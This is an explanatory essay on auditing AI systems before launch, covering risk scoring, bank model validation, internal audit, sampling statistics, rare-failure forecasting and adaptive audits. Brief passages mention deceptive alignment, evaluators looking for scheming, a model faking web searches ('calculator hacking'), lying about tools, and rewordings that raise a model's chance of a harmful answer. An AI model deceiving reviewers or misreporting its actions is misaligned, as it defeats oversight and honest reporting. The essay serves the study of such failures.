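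The statistician Donald Wheeler points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores multiply to only 120 different values. Under the car industry's own definitions, a dangerous fault that affects one car in three and has a moderately high chance of being detected at the design stage scores 360. An equally common flaw in the car's finish that nobody can detect at that stage gets the same score.

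Wheeler would write the three scores side by side, severity first. The CV failures then become 856, 674 and 488, with career breaks at the top and copied phrases at the bottom. This method also has a drawback, which a reader of Wheeler's column raised by asking whether 811 is a higher risk than 799. A failure scored 811 is slightly more severe but very rare and easy to catch, while one scored 799 happens nearly all the time and is very hard to spot.

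The car industry has also stopped multiplying the scores. AIAG (2019), a US industry group, announced a joint FMEA handbook with its German counterpart that June. The software company PTC explains that the new method replaces the multiplied score with an "action priority", which depends on the combination of scores and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

Multiplying is fine when the factors are real measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) estimates risk as the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. An auditor could do this for the CV model by counting the batches of CVs that the software garbles and the qualified applicants it wrongly rejects in each one. The paper's own FMEA of AI systems leaves out the scores and lists causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions by an AI agent,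 for instance, it lists excessive permissions as a cause and human confirmation as a control.

The list of possible failures is probably worth more than their ranking. Even Wheeler, who never uses FMEA, accepts that doing one before production can reveal something the team had overlooked. But the list covers only failures that somebody thought of, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that a part-by-part method can't detect complex ethical failures of the whole system.

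The method also becomes vague when there is no experience to draw on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers and the model later takes harmful actions. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. These ratings are a reason to investigate further, which is how the paper uses them, but they give an auditor nothing specific to test.

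### How banks validate their models

Banks have a longer tradition of reviewing models before use. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, described what two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, expected. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had issued guidance on validation in 2000.

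Its main principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get the model changed. These critics need the right incentives, enough technical skill and enough influence inside the bank. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They examine its design and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. They keep checking the model after the bank starts using it and review it at least once a year.

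Under the guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight limits, until someone has fixed them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. An internal audit team then checks whether the validators are doing their job, and no one who helped validate models should take part in that assessment. Raji and colleagues have one team of auditors, while a bank has two layers of review, and the bank's validators have more power than those auditors.

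Banks also have a stronger motive to find faults, because they lose money when a credit model underestimates defaults. When a CV model wrongly rejects people, the applicants bear most of the harm, and neither the vendor nor the employer may ever notice. A company that adopts the banks' procedure may therefore apply it less diligently unless a law or a customer requires results.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps effective challenge and still describes validation as generally happening before first use, though a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model sooner, with limits on use or closer monitoring. But it drops the annual review and the instruction to reject models that can't be fixed. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise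 a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that uses a language model to score loan applications therefore has to choose its own controls, even though the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model used for the same task. This makes the 2011 text the better template for an AI company.

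### Internal audit at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, could also set up the second layer that banks use, an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a chief audit executive who would report directly to the board and propose an annual audit plan for its approval. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

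The auditors would work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities accurately measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. At the system level, they would check the company's defences, such as protection against theft of the weights, access controls for unreleased models, and incident response. At the governance level, they would examine who approves releases and who can overrule a safety objection.

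Model-level audits cost the most, and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but a company can look well run from its documents and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

One proposal treats a yearly audit of high-risk areas as the baseline. Auditors could return to fast-changing areas every quarter or half-year, carry out a rapid six-to-eight-week review after an incident, and run automated checks continuously. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, roughly the pace the proposal cites, a yearly model audit would come before only about one release in three. A company that wants an audit before every launch therefore has to schedule audits by release rather than by date.

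The auditors would use four kinds of information:

- structural: organisation charts, policies and board minutes
- procedural: documents that describe how controls and tests are supposed to work
- operational: interviews, walkthroughs and incident records
- technical: logs, test results, code and, where necessary, model weights

The first two mostly show what the company intends, so auditors need the others to find out what it does. Technical access carries the greatest security risk because stolen weights could cause catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. When auditors still can't see enough, they should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

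The proposal favours a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees who move over from a safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped design. This design is sensible, but it is based on experience in other industries. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on frontier companies went beyond technical questions to company-wide governance, so there isn't yet much of a record to judge it by.

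### Who can stop a launch

Before testing starts, the company should write down the threshold for passing, the number of test cases, and what happens if the model fails, because once a team has seen a result, it can usually find a reason to accept it. If the CV model's impact ratio for women is 0.78, for example, somebody will say that 0.80 is only a rule of thumb. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough, and suggest that companies develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, where a risk below a stated level counts as tolerable.

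After each fix, the auditor should repeat the full set of tests, because training a model to stop penalising career breaks, for example, may change its other behaviour. Some of the test cases should be new, because engineers may have tuned the model to the old ones.

Retests also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. The moderation classifier with a true error rate of 6%, against a permitted 4%, passed a test of 400 posts nearly half the time. If the company may resubmit it unchanged with a fresh sample, it has about an 85% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Requiring a documented change before each retest and reporting every attempt both make it harder to pass by luck.

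Some risk will remain after the fixes, and somebody has to accept it. The CV vendor might launch before it has solved the problem of two-column CVs, provided that a recruiter reads every CV the software can't parse. Bank regulators call such measures compensating controls. The report should name the person who signs off on the remaining risk, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

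Raji and colleagues let auditors inform the launch decision but leave the decision itself to the company's leadership. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a bank's control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff could grant only temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to deadlines or limits on use. Gomez and colleagues describe auditors who would check whether the approval process works and report to the board, but would not approve releases themselves.

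An AI company could combine these arrangements. Validators could block a launch, a senior executive could overrule them in writing, and internal auditors could report every such decision to the board. The auditors should not hold the veto, since they would later have to audit their own approvals.

### Can insiders be independent?

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Gomez and colleagues report the same worry, described as "marking one's own homework". Reporting to the board protects an auditor from pressure by product managers, but it helps much less if the board also wants to launch quickly.

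Defenders of internal audit reply that only insiders see the design in time to change it. When Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020, outside auditors typically had only black-box access to finished systems. An outside auditor could discover that a finished photo booth's smile trigger ignores some customers, but an insider could raise the problem while the designers were still deciding whether to turn the trigger on by default.

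This reply is partly right. Insiders have an advantage in timing, but much of their advantage in access exists because companies choose not to share it. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited access to the internal reasoning of two models to look for scheming. A company can give outsiders access by contract, but it can't make its own employees independent that way. It therefore makes sense for insiders to look for faults during development and for outsiders to check their conclusions before launch.

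The bank regulators advised in 2011 that independence be judged by actions and outcomes, including whether the bank had changed models because of validation. A board can apply this test to its own auditors. If they have reviewed thirty launches and never delayed one, the products may all have been excellent, but the board should ask which faults the auditors found and what the company did about them.

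## How are test cases drawn, and how many are needed?

Auditors draw test cases from a sampling frame, a list or store of cases that stands in for the population. For a system already in use, the frame can be a log of what people did with it. Before launch no such log exists, so auditors have to find cases elsewhere, and every substitute differs from real use in ways that a larger sample won't fix.

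### Where the cases come from

Historical records, such as the CVs an employer received last year, describe real people, but they go out of date and rarely show how rejected applicants would have performed.

Synthetic cases, which the auditor writes or generates, are cheap and easy to control, but their mix depends on what the auditor thought of. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

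In a pilot, real people use the actual system, so the auditor can see how they react to it. But the participants are often volunteers or friendly customers, and a pilot of a few weeks can't cover seasonal changes.

An employer can also run a new CV model alongside its old process for a month without showing recruiters the new scores. Engineers call this shadow running. The inputs are real and current, but because nobody acts on the scores, the run can't show how recruiters would use them or how applicants would adapt.

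Replay is a similar method that draws test cases from stored traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations. The researchers pick past conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After launch, the researchers check real conversations in the same way and compare the misbehaviour rates with those from the replay.

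OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can probably fix.

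Replay was best at predicting large changes. Where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older method, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in 7. But across all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

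The replayed conversations also left out business customers, chats with file attachments and users who had opted out of data sharing. All of them began with an older model, so they can't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

Outside auditors rarely have access to such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to agentic work, such as lying about tools, which is rare in those older chats.

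### Random, stratified and weighted samples

A good sampling frame is little use if the auditor takes whichever cases are easiest to get, such as the first 1,000 CVs in a folder. Nobody knows what chance each case had of being selected for a convenience sample like this, so no formula can turn the sample's failure rate into a rate for the population. Prompts that red teamers chose because they cause failures have the same limitation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

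In a probability sample, every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The simplest kind, a simple random sample, gives all cases the same chance. Suppose 100,000 people apply through a hiring platform and 2% belong to a particular minority. A simple random sample of 1,000 applicants will contain about 20 members of that minority, though it could easily contain 12 or 28. If the model fails on 4 of the 20, the estimated failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

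A stratified sample divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws from each separately. The auditor could take 500 of the 2,000 minority applicants and 500 of the other 98,000. If the failure rate for minority applicants is again 20%, the interval narrows to about 16.5% to 23.5%.

The combined sample is now half minority applicants, so its overall failure rate would be misleading. To correct this, the auditor weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

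| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| In the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 196 |
| Weight | 4 | 196 |
| Failures in the sample | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated failures in the population | 400 | 9,800 |

The weighted estimate is 10,200 failures among 100,000 applicants, or 10.2%. Without weights, the auditor would have reported 15%. Statisticians call this weighting method the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies it to testing AI models.

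Stratifying this way makes the overall rate less precise, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 percentage points either way, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. An auditor who cared only about the overall rate would use Neyman allocation, which sizes each stratum's sample by its population and by how much results vary within it. Here that would mean sampling about 26 minority applicants, far too few to judge how the model treats them. The auditor therefore has to decide, before drawing the sample, whether it matters more to measure the overall rate precisely or to learn how the model treats minority applicants.

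Auditors can also give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested small language models on about 100,000 variants of each of several maths problems. Failures clustered on a few inputs. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often and weighting the results to compensate, the researchers matched the precision of uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. They kept some uniform sampling because weighting can't account for failures that had no chance of being selected.

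*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive method that uses early results to choose later queries. In an audit of a hate-speech model, 144 queries chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 5,956 stratified ones.

### How precise is the result?

If a share p of n random cases fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is approximately:

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n )

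Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. For the gap between two groups, the uncertainties of both rates add up:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 500 cases per group and failure rates near 10%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups' failure rates is about 3.7 percentage points either way. If the auditor finds a gap of 3 points, the true gap could be zero or nearly 7. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,900 cases per group.

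The smaller group largely determines the margin. If 980 of the same 1,000 cases come from one group and 20 from the other, the margin is about 13 points. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to divide cases between groups to give the best chance of detecting unfairness.

Some measures need far more data because they use only part of each group. *KAISEN* (2026) compares how often clinical risk models flag patients who have the condition across groups, so patients without it don't count. In its simulations, a test with 500 patients per group detected a true gap of 5 points only 9% of the time, while a test with 12,000 per group detected it 88% of the time. The median subgroup in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

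### Testing many groups at once

An audit may compare dozens of groups, including combinations such as older women. If the auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level, and none has a real problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the auditor flags a group only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing is wrong, is below 0.0025. This prevents most false alarms but causes the auditor to miss more real problems.

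*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/20, and flags every group up to the last one below its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03 and the other sixteen are large, the first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags three groups. Bonferroni's correction would flag one.

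The procedure needs reliable p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated the procedure with four statistical tests, and two of them produced substantially too many false flags at the group sizes simulated.

An auditor can also have an algorithm search the data for groups on which the system does badly. The same data can't confirm the finding, because the algorithm chose the group for its high error rate in that data. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* suggests searching one part of the data and testing the groups on the rest.

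Some groups are too small for even the worst result to count as evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size would have to be. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 90% of all applicants. If it treats everyone alike, it has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of rejecting all 28 members of a small group, so even that result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The audit report should list such a group as untested rather than passed.

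### When nothing fails

The formula for a failure rate breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Instead, the auditor can ask how high the true rate could be and still plausibly produce a clean test. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

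The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any rate above the bound, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table converts the bound into daily failures for a system with a million uses a day:

| Clean cases | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
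| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 cases. An auditor who accepts 90% confidence needs fewer cases. At that level, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate (*CORE-RL*, 2026).

Kaur applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful responses could still plausibly have a harm rate of 1 in 174. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would pass without a harmful response 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models is harder still, and an auditor would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of showing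 that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate.

The bound applies only to the population the cases came from. A model could pass thousands of cases and still fail most of its users if it fails on a kind of request that they send constantly but the test almost never includes.

### Duplicates and leaks

These formulas assume independent cases, but test writers often generate many cases from one template, and a model that handles one version of a question will usually handle the others. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

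Suppose 300 clean cases come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300 cases are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that substituting this smaller number is only a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence between cases for formal reports.

The problem can be worse in real benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation near 0.9 between questions that share a rule. All its questions together give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

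Weaker correlation within clusters also matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a general-knowledge benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Telling the fourth- and fifth-ranked models apart appeared to require 432 questions, but correcting for clustering by subject raised the estimate to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

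Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

Overlap between the test and training data makes the failure rate look too low, and a larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Someone who applies for six jobs may have one CV in the training data and a nearly identical one in the test. If a fifth of the test CVs have leaked in this way, and the model fails on none of those but on 10% of the others, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 8% rather than 10%.

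Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, lists other ways data can leak, including training on data from after the test period and fitting preprocessing steps to the whole dataset before splitting it. Pandey recommends that every team state, before launch, how it built the test set, where the time boundary lies, and what share of test cases nearly duplicate training cases. An auditor without access to the training data can't check that share, so new or private cases are safer.

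### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Few auditors can run three million tests to rule out more than one failure a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Their method relies on this chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. It lets an auditor rank prompts by risk even if every answer so far was safe.

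They estimate this probability, p, for each prompt in a small test and use the ten highest values to project p for the riskiest prompt in a larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that −ln p for the riskiest prompt should shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 0.0001, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.89 at 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to a p of about 0.02. No prompt in the test worked more than once in 1,000 attempts, but one of the 100,000 is forecast to work about once in 50.

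Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a problem that is likely to grow, but a factor of ten is a large error for a launch decision.

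Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but doesn't count the same advice given in other words. A smaller experiment that searched whole answers for key terms also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also didn't test forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, whereas popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day.

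In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

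Their results also show that asking only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts per request. An ordinary rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about others.

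*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors with only black-box access a way to estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. To study runaway answers, Eshra and colleagues find the prompts that produce the longest replies, generate variations on them, and again keep those that produce the longest replies. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps, so three steps of 1 in 10 each give a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution built with random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

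Replay uses realistic prompts but has too few of them to measure very rare failures. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate it can measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur five times a day in a system handling a million messages a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations in future replays and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in the stratified sample of applicants. That could lower the limit, but it would not help with failures that arise only from abilities the old model lacked.

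## Can an auditor choose cases along the way and still draw a firm conclusion?

A conventional sampling plan fixes the cases and their number before the auditor sees any results. Many auditors instead run adaptive audits, using earlier results to choose the next case and decide when to stop. For example, if a model misreads two of the first ten CVs, and both came from people who had changed careers, the auditor will want to test more career changers' CVs next and stop once the problem is obvious.

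The main reason to choose cases along the way is that each one can take a lot of work to check. An expert has to judge whether a language model has read a patient's notes correctly, for example, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* cites practitioners' guides that recommend suites of only 10 to 50 cases. Random sampling would waste most of them. Suppose a model reads 60% of career changers' CVs correctly and 96% of everyone else's, and career changers make up 5% of applicants. Overall accuracy is still 94%, and 50 random CVs would include only two or three from career changers. An auditor who suspects a problem with career changers' CVs can choose all 50 from that group.

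### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result once. Suppose an auditor swaps names on CVs, and the model favours neither set of names. The auditor checks for an imbalance after every 100 pairs on which the model treats the two copies differently, up to 1,000 pairs. Each check alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the ten checks is about 19%. An auditor who keeps checking without limit is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if the model has no bias.

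Hand-picked cases also can't give a failure rate for the population, so the auditor needs a question that steered cases can answer.

### Two null hypotheses

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* asks whether the system has any failure mode at all. Write μ(S) for the share of the population in a subgroup S, and V(S) for the system's average score on it. A failure mode is a subgroup with μ(S) ≥ ε and V(S) < q, where the auditor sets the minimum size ε and the required score q. The researchers then set up two null hypotheses:

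- The model's null: every subgroup with μ(S) ≥ ε has V(S) ≥ q, so there is no failure mode.
- The auditor's null: by case number m at the latest, the auditor's strategy will have settled on subgroups with V(S) < q.

If the auditor can reject the model's null, the system has failed. If the auditor can reject their own null, the system has passed this audit. If the money runs out before either happens, the audit is inconclusive.

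The definition of a failure mode is stricter than it looks, because a subgroup can be any set of cases, even one that nobody could describe. For example, if a model always reads a given CV the same way and misreads 1% of all CVs, those CVs and another 4% that it reads correctly form a subgroup of 5% with an accuracy of 80%. If the required accuracy is 90%, this model has a failure mode. But an auditor could sample from that subgroup only by predicting from the CVs alone which ones the model will misread. In practice, the audit therefore looks for failures that somebody can predict.

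### Betting against the system

To test the model's null, the auditor keeps a running measure of evidence called an e-process. It works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, and before each case chooses a subgroup that the system may handle badly. The auditor then draws a case at random from that subgroup, scores the answer, and multiplies the stake by

(probability of this result if accuracy is q − δ) / (probability of this result if accuracy is q)

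where δ is a margin that the auditor picks in advance. Suppose the required accuracy is 0.9 and the auditor bets on 0.8. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.2/0.1, or 2. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The auditor rejects the model's null as soon as the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted false alarm rate of 5%. After 20 cases, the stake depends on the number of failures:

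| Failures in 20 cases | Stake | Reject? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 5.5 | No |
| 6 | 12 | No |
| 7 | 28 | Yes |
| 8 | 62 | Yes |

If the true accuracy is exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1 after rounding, so the bet is fair. If the system is better than that, the auditor loses on average. In a fair game with a starting stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, players could quit on reaching 20 and take home more than 1 on average, which a fair game rules out. This argument works for any stopping rule and any sequence of subgroups, so the auditor can check the results after every case and follow any hunch about which subgroup to test next.

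With 20 cases fixed in advance, five failures would be enough to reject the system, since a system with 90% accuracy makes five or more only about 4% of the time. The e-process needs seven failures in 20 cases because it allows this freedom. But five failures in a row raise the stake to 32, so if the system does terribly on a subgroup, the audit can end after five cases.

The number of cases needed to reach a verdict depends on how poorly the system performs on the subgroup. At 60% accuracy, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 15 cases, and at 80% after about 70. An accuracy of 87% still violates the standard, but successes then shrink the stake faster than failures increase it, so an auditor using this bet will usually miss the problem.

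The auditor can improve the bet by estimating the subgroup's accuracy as results come in. If the earlier cases suggest 60%, a failure now multiplies the stake by 4 and a success by 0.67, and a verdict takes about 10 cases instead of 15. The estimate may use only earlier cases, because a bet placed after seeing the result would always win.

A slow start also makes rejection harder. If the first 20 answers are all correct because the auditor was looking in the wrong place, the stake falls to 0.09, and the auditor then needs eight straight failures to reject instead of five. To limit this problem, the researchers divide the stake among many possible starting points, so that part of it remains when the auditor finds the right subgroup.

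The guarantee restricts the auditor in only a few ways. They must fix the required accuracy, the minimum subgroup size and the false alarm rate beforehand, choose each subgroup before seeing its score, and draw cases at random within it. Thirty prompts that an engineer wrote because they looked hard don't meet these conditions, since nobody knows what share of real use they represent. The researchers acknowledge this problem for audits that generate their own cases. A failure found that way may belong to a subgroup smaller than the minimum, and a pass covers only the generator's version of the population. Many suites of 10 to 50 cases have the same problem, so an e-process alone won't make their conclusions rigorous.

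### What it takes to pass

The auditor tests their own null hypothesis with a similar bet in the other direction. With a required accuracy of 0.9 and a bet on 0.95, each success multiplies the stake by 1.06 and each failure halves it. The stake takes at least 56 straight successes to reach 20 times its starting value. Each failure adds about 13 to the number of successes needed.

This bet can't begin before case m. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* proves that no valid test can reject the auditor's null before then more often than its false alarm rate allows. Until that point, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have exactly the same results as one who never will. The choice of m therefore determines how thorough the search must be before a pass is possible, and the researchers recommend a larger m for high-risk uses and rarer failures.

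Both null hypotheses can be false at once. If the system has a failure mode and the auditor's strategy would never find it, the correct result is a pass. A pass certifies the whole system only if the strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on subgroups that score below the requirement. The two hypotheses then become exact opposites as m grows without limit.

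Some strategies meet this condition. An auditor can sample at random and train a model to predict where the system fails, or use an algorithm that keeps some of its budget for unexplored regions. But the theorem only describes what happens in the limit, so an auditor can't use it to work out how large m has to be for a given system. After 250 cases, even an auditor using a consistent strategy may still be searching in the wrong region.

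### How well it worked

The researchers first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated a model instead of testing a real one, assigning each combination of subject and level a probability of a correct answer, so that they knew where the failures were. Biology and physics met the required accuracy of 85% in all four versions of the simulation. Chemistry also met it in one version, but its accuracy was only 25–40% in the worst version, 50–75% in the middle one and 60–77% in the mildest.

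The automated auditor couldn't see the subject labels. It converted each question into a list of numbers that represent its meaning. After every answer, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, then drew its next case from the questions with the lowest predicted scores. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, m was 40, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

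Adaptive auditors detected the failures far more often than auditors that sampled evenly across known subgroups or followed a model trained beforehand. The best version combined the running estimate of accuracy with the divided stake. An auditor that knew the failure mode from the start could finish in 15 to 25 questions. When the system met the standard in chemistry, no method reported a failure mode, but the methods that were better at finding failures needed substantially more questions to declare a pass. They kept finding the system's weakest areas, and weak areas that still meet the standard produce fewer successes to bet on. Setting m to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

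The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that had extracted social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model gave 2,268 answers, one for each of 28 categories in each note. These matched human experts' answers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% on whether a patient was high priority to 100% on the date of last drug use. Eleven categories fell below the required rate of 83%. Across 40 runs of up to 400 answers each, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being told which they were. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The same combination of methods again detected the problem more often than any other auditor except one that knew the weak categories in advance.

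These targets were fairly easy to find because they were large. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and the 11 weak categories together made up 39% of the clinical answers, far above the 5% minimum for a failure mode. A fault that affects only 5% of cases could take much longer to find. The experiments also used only automated auditors. The guarantee against false alarms would also hold for a human expert who followed the rules, but the experiments did not test how well a human would search.

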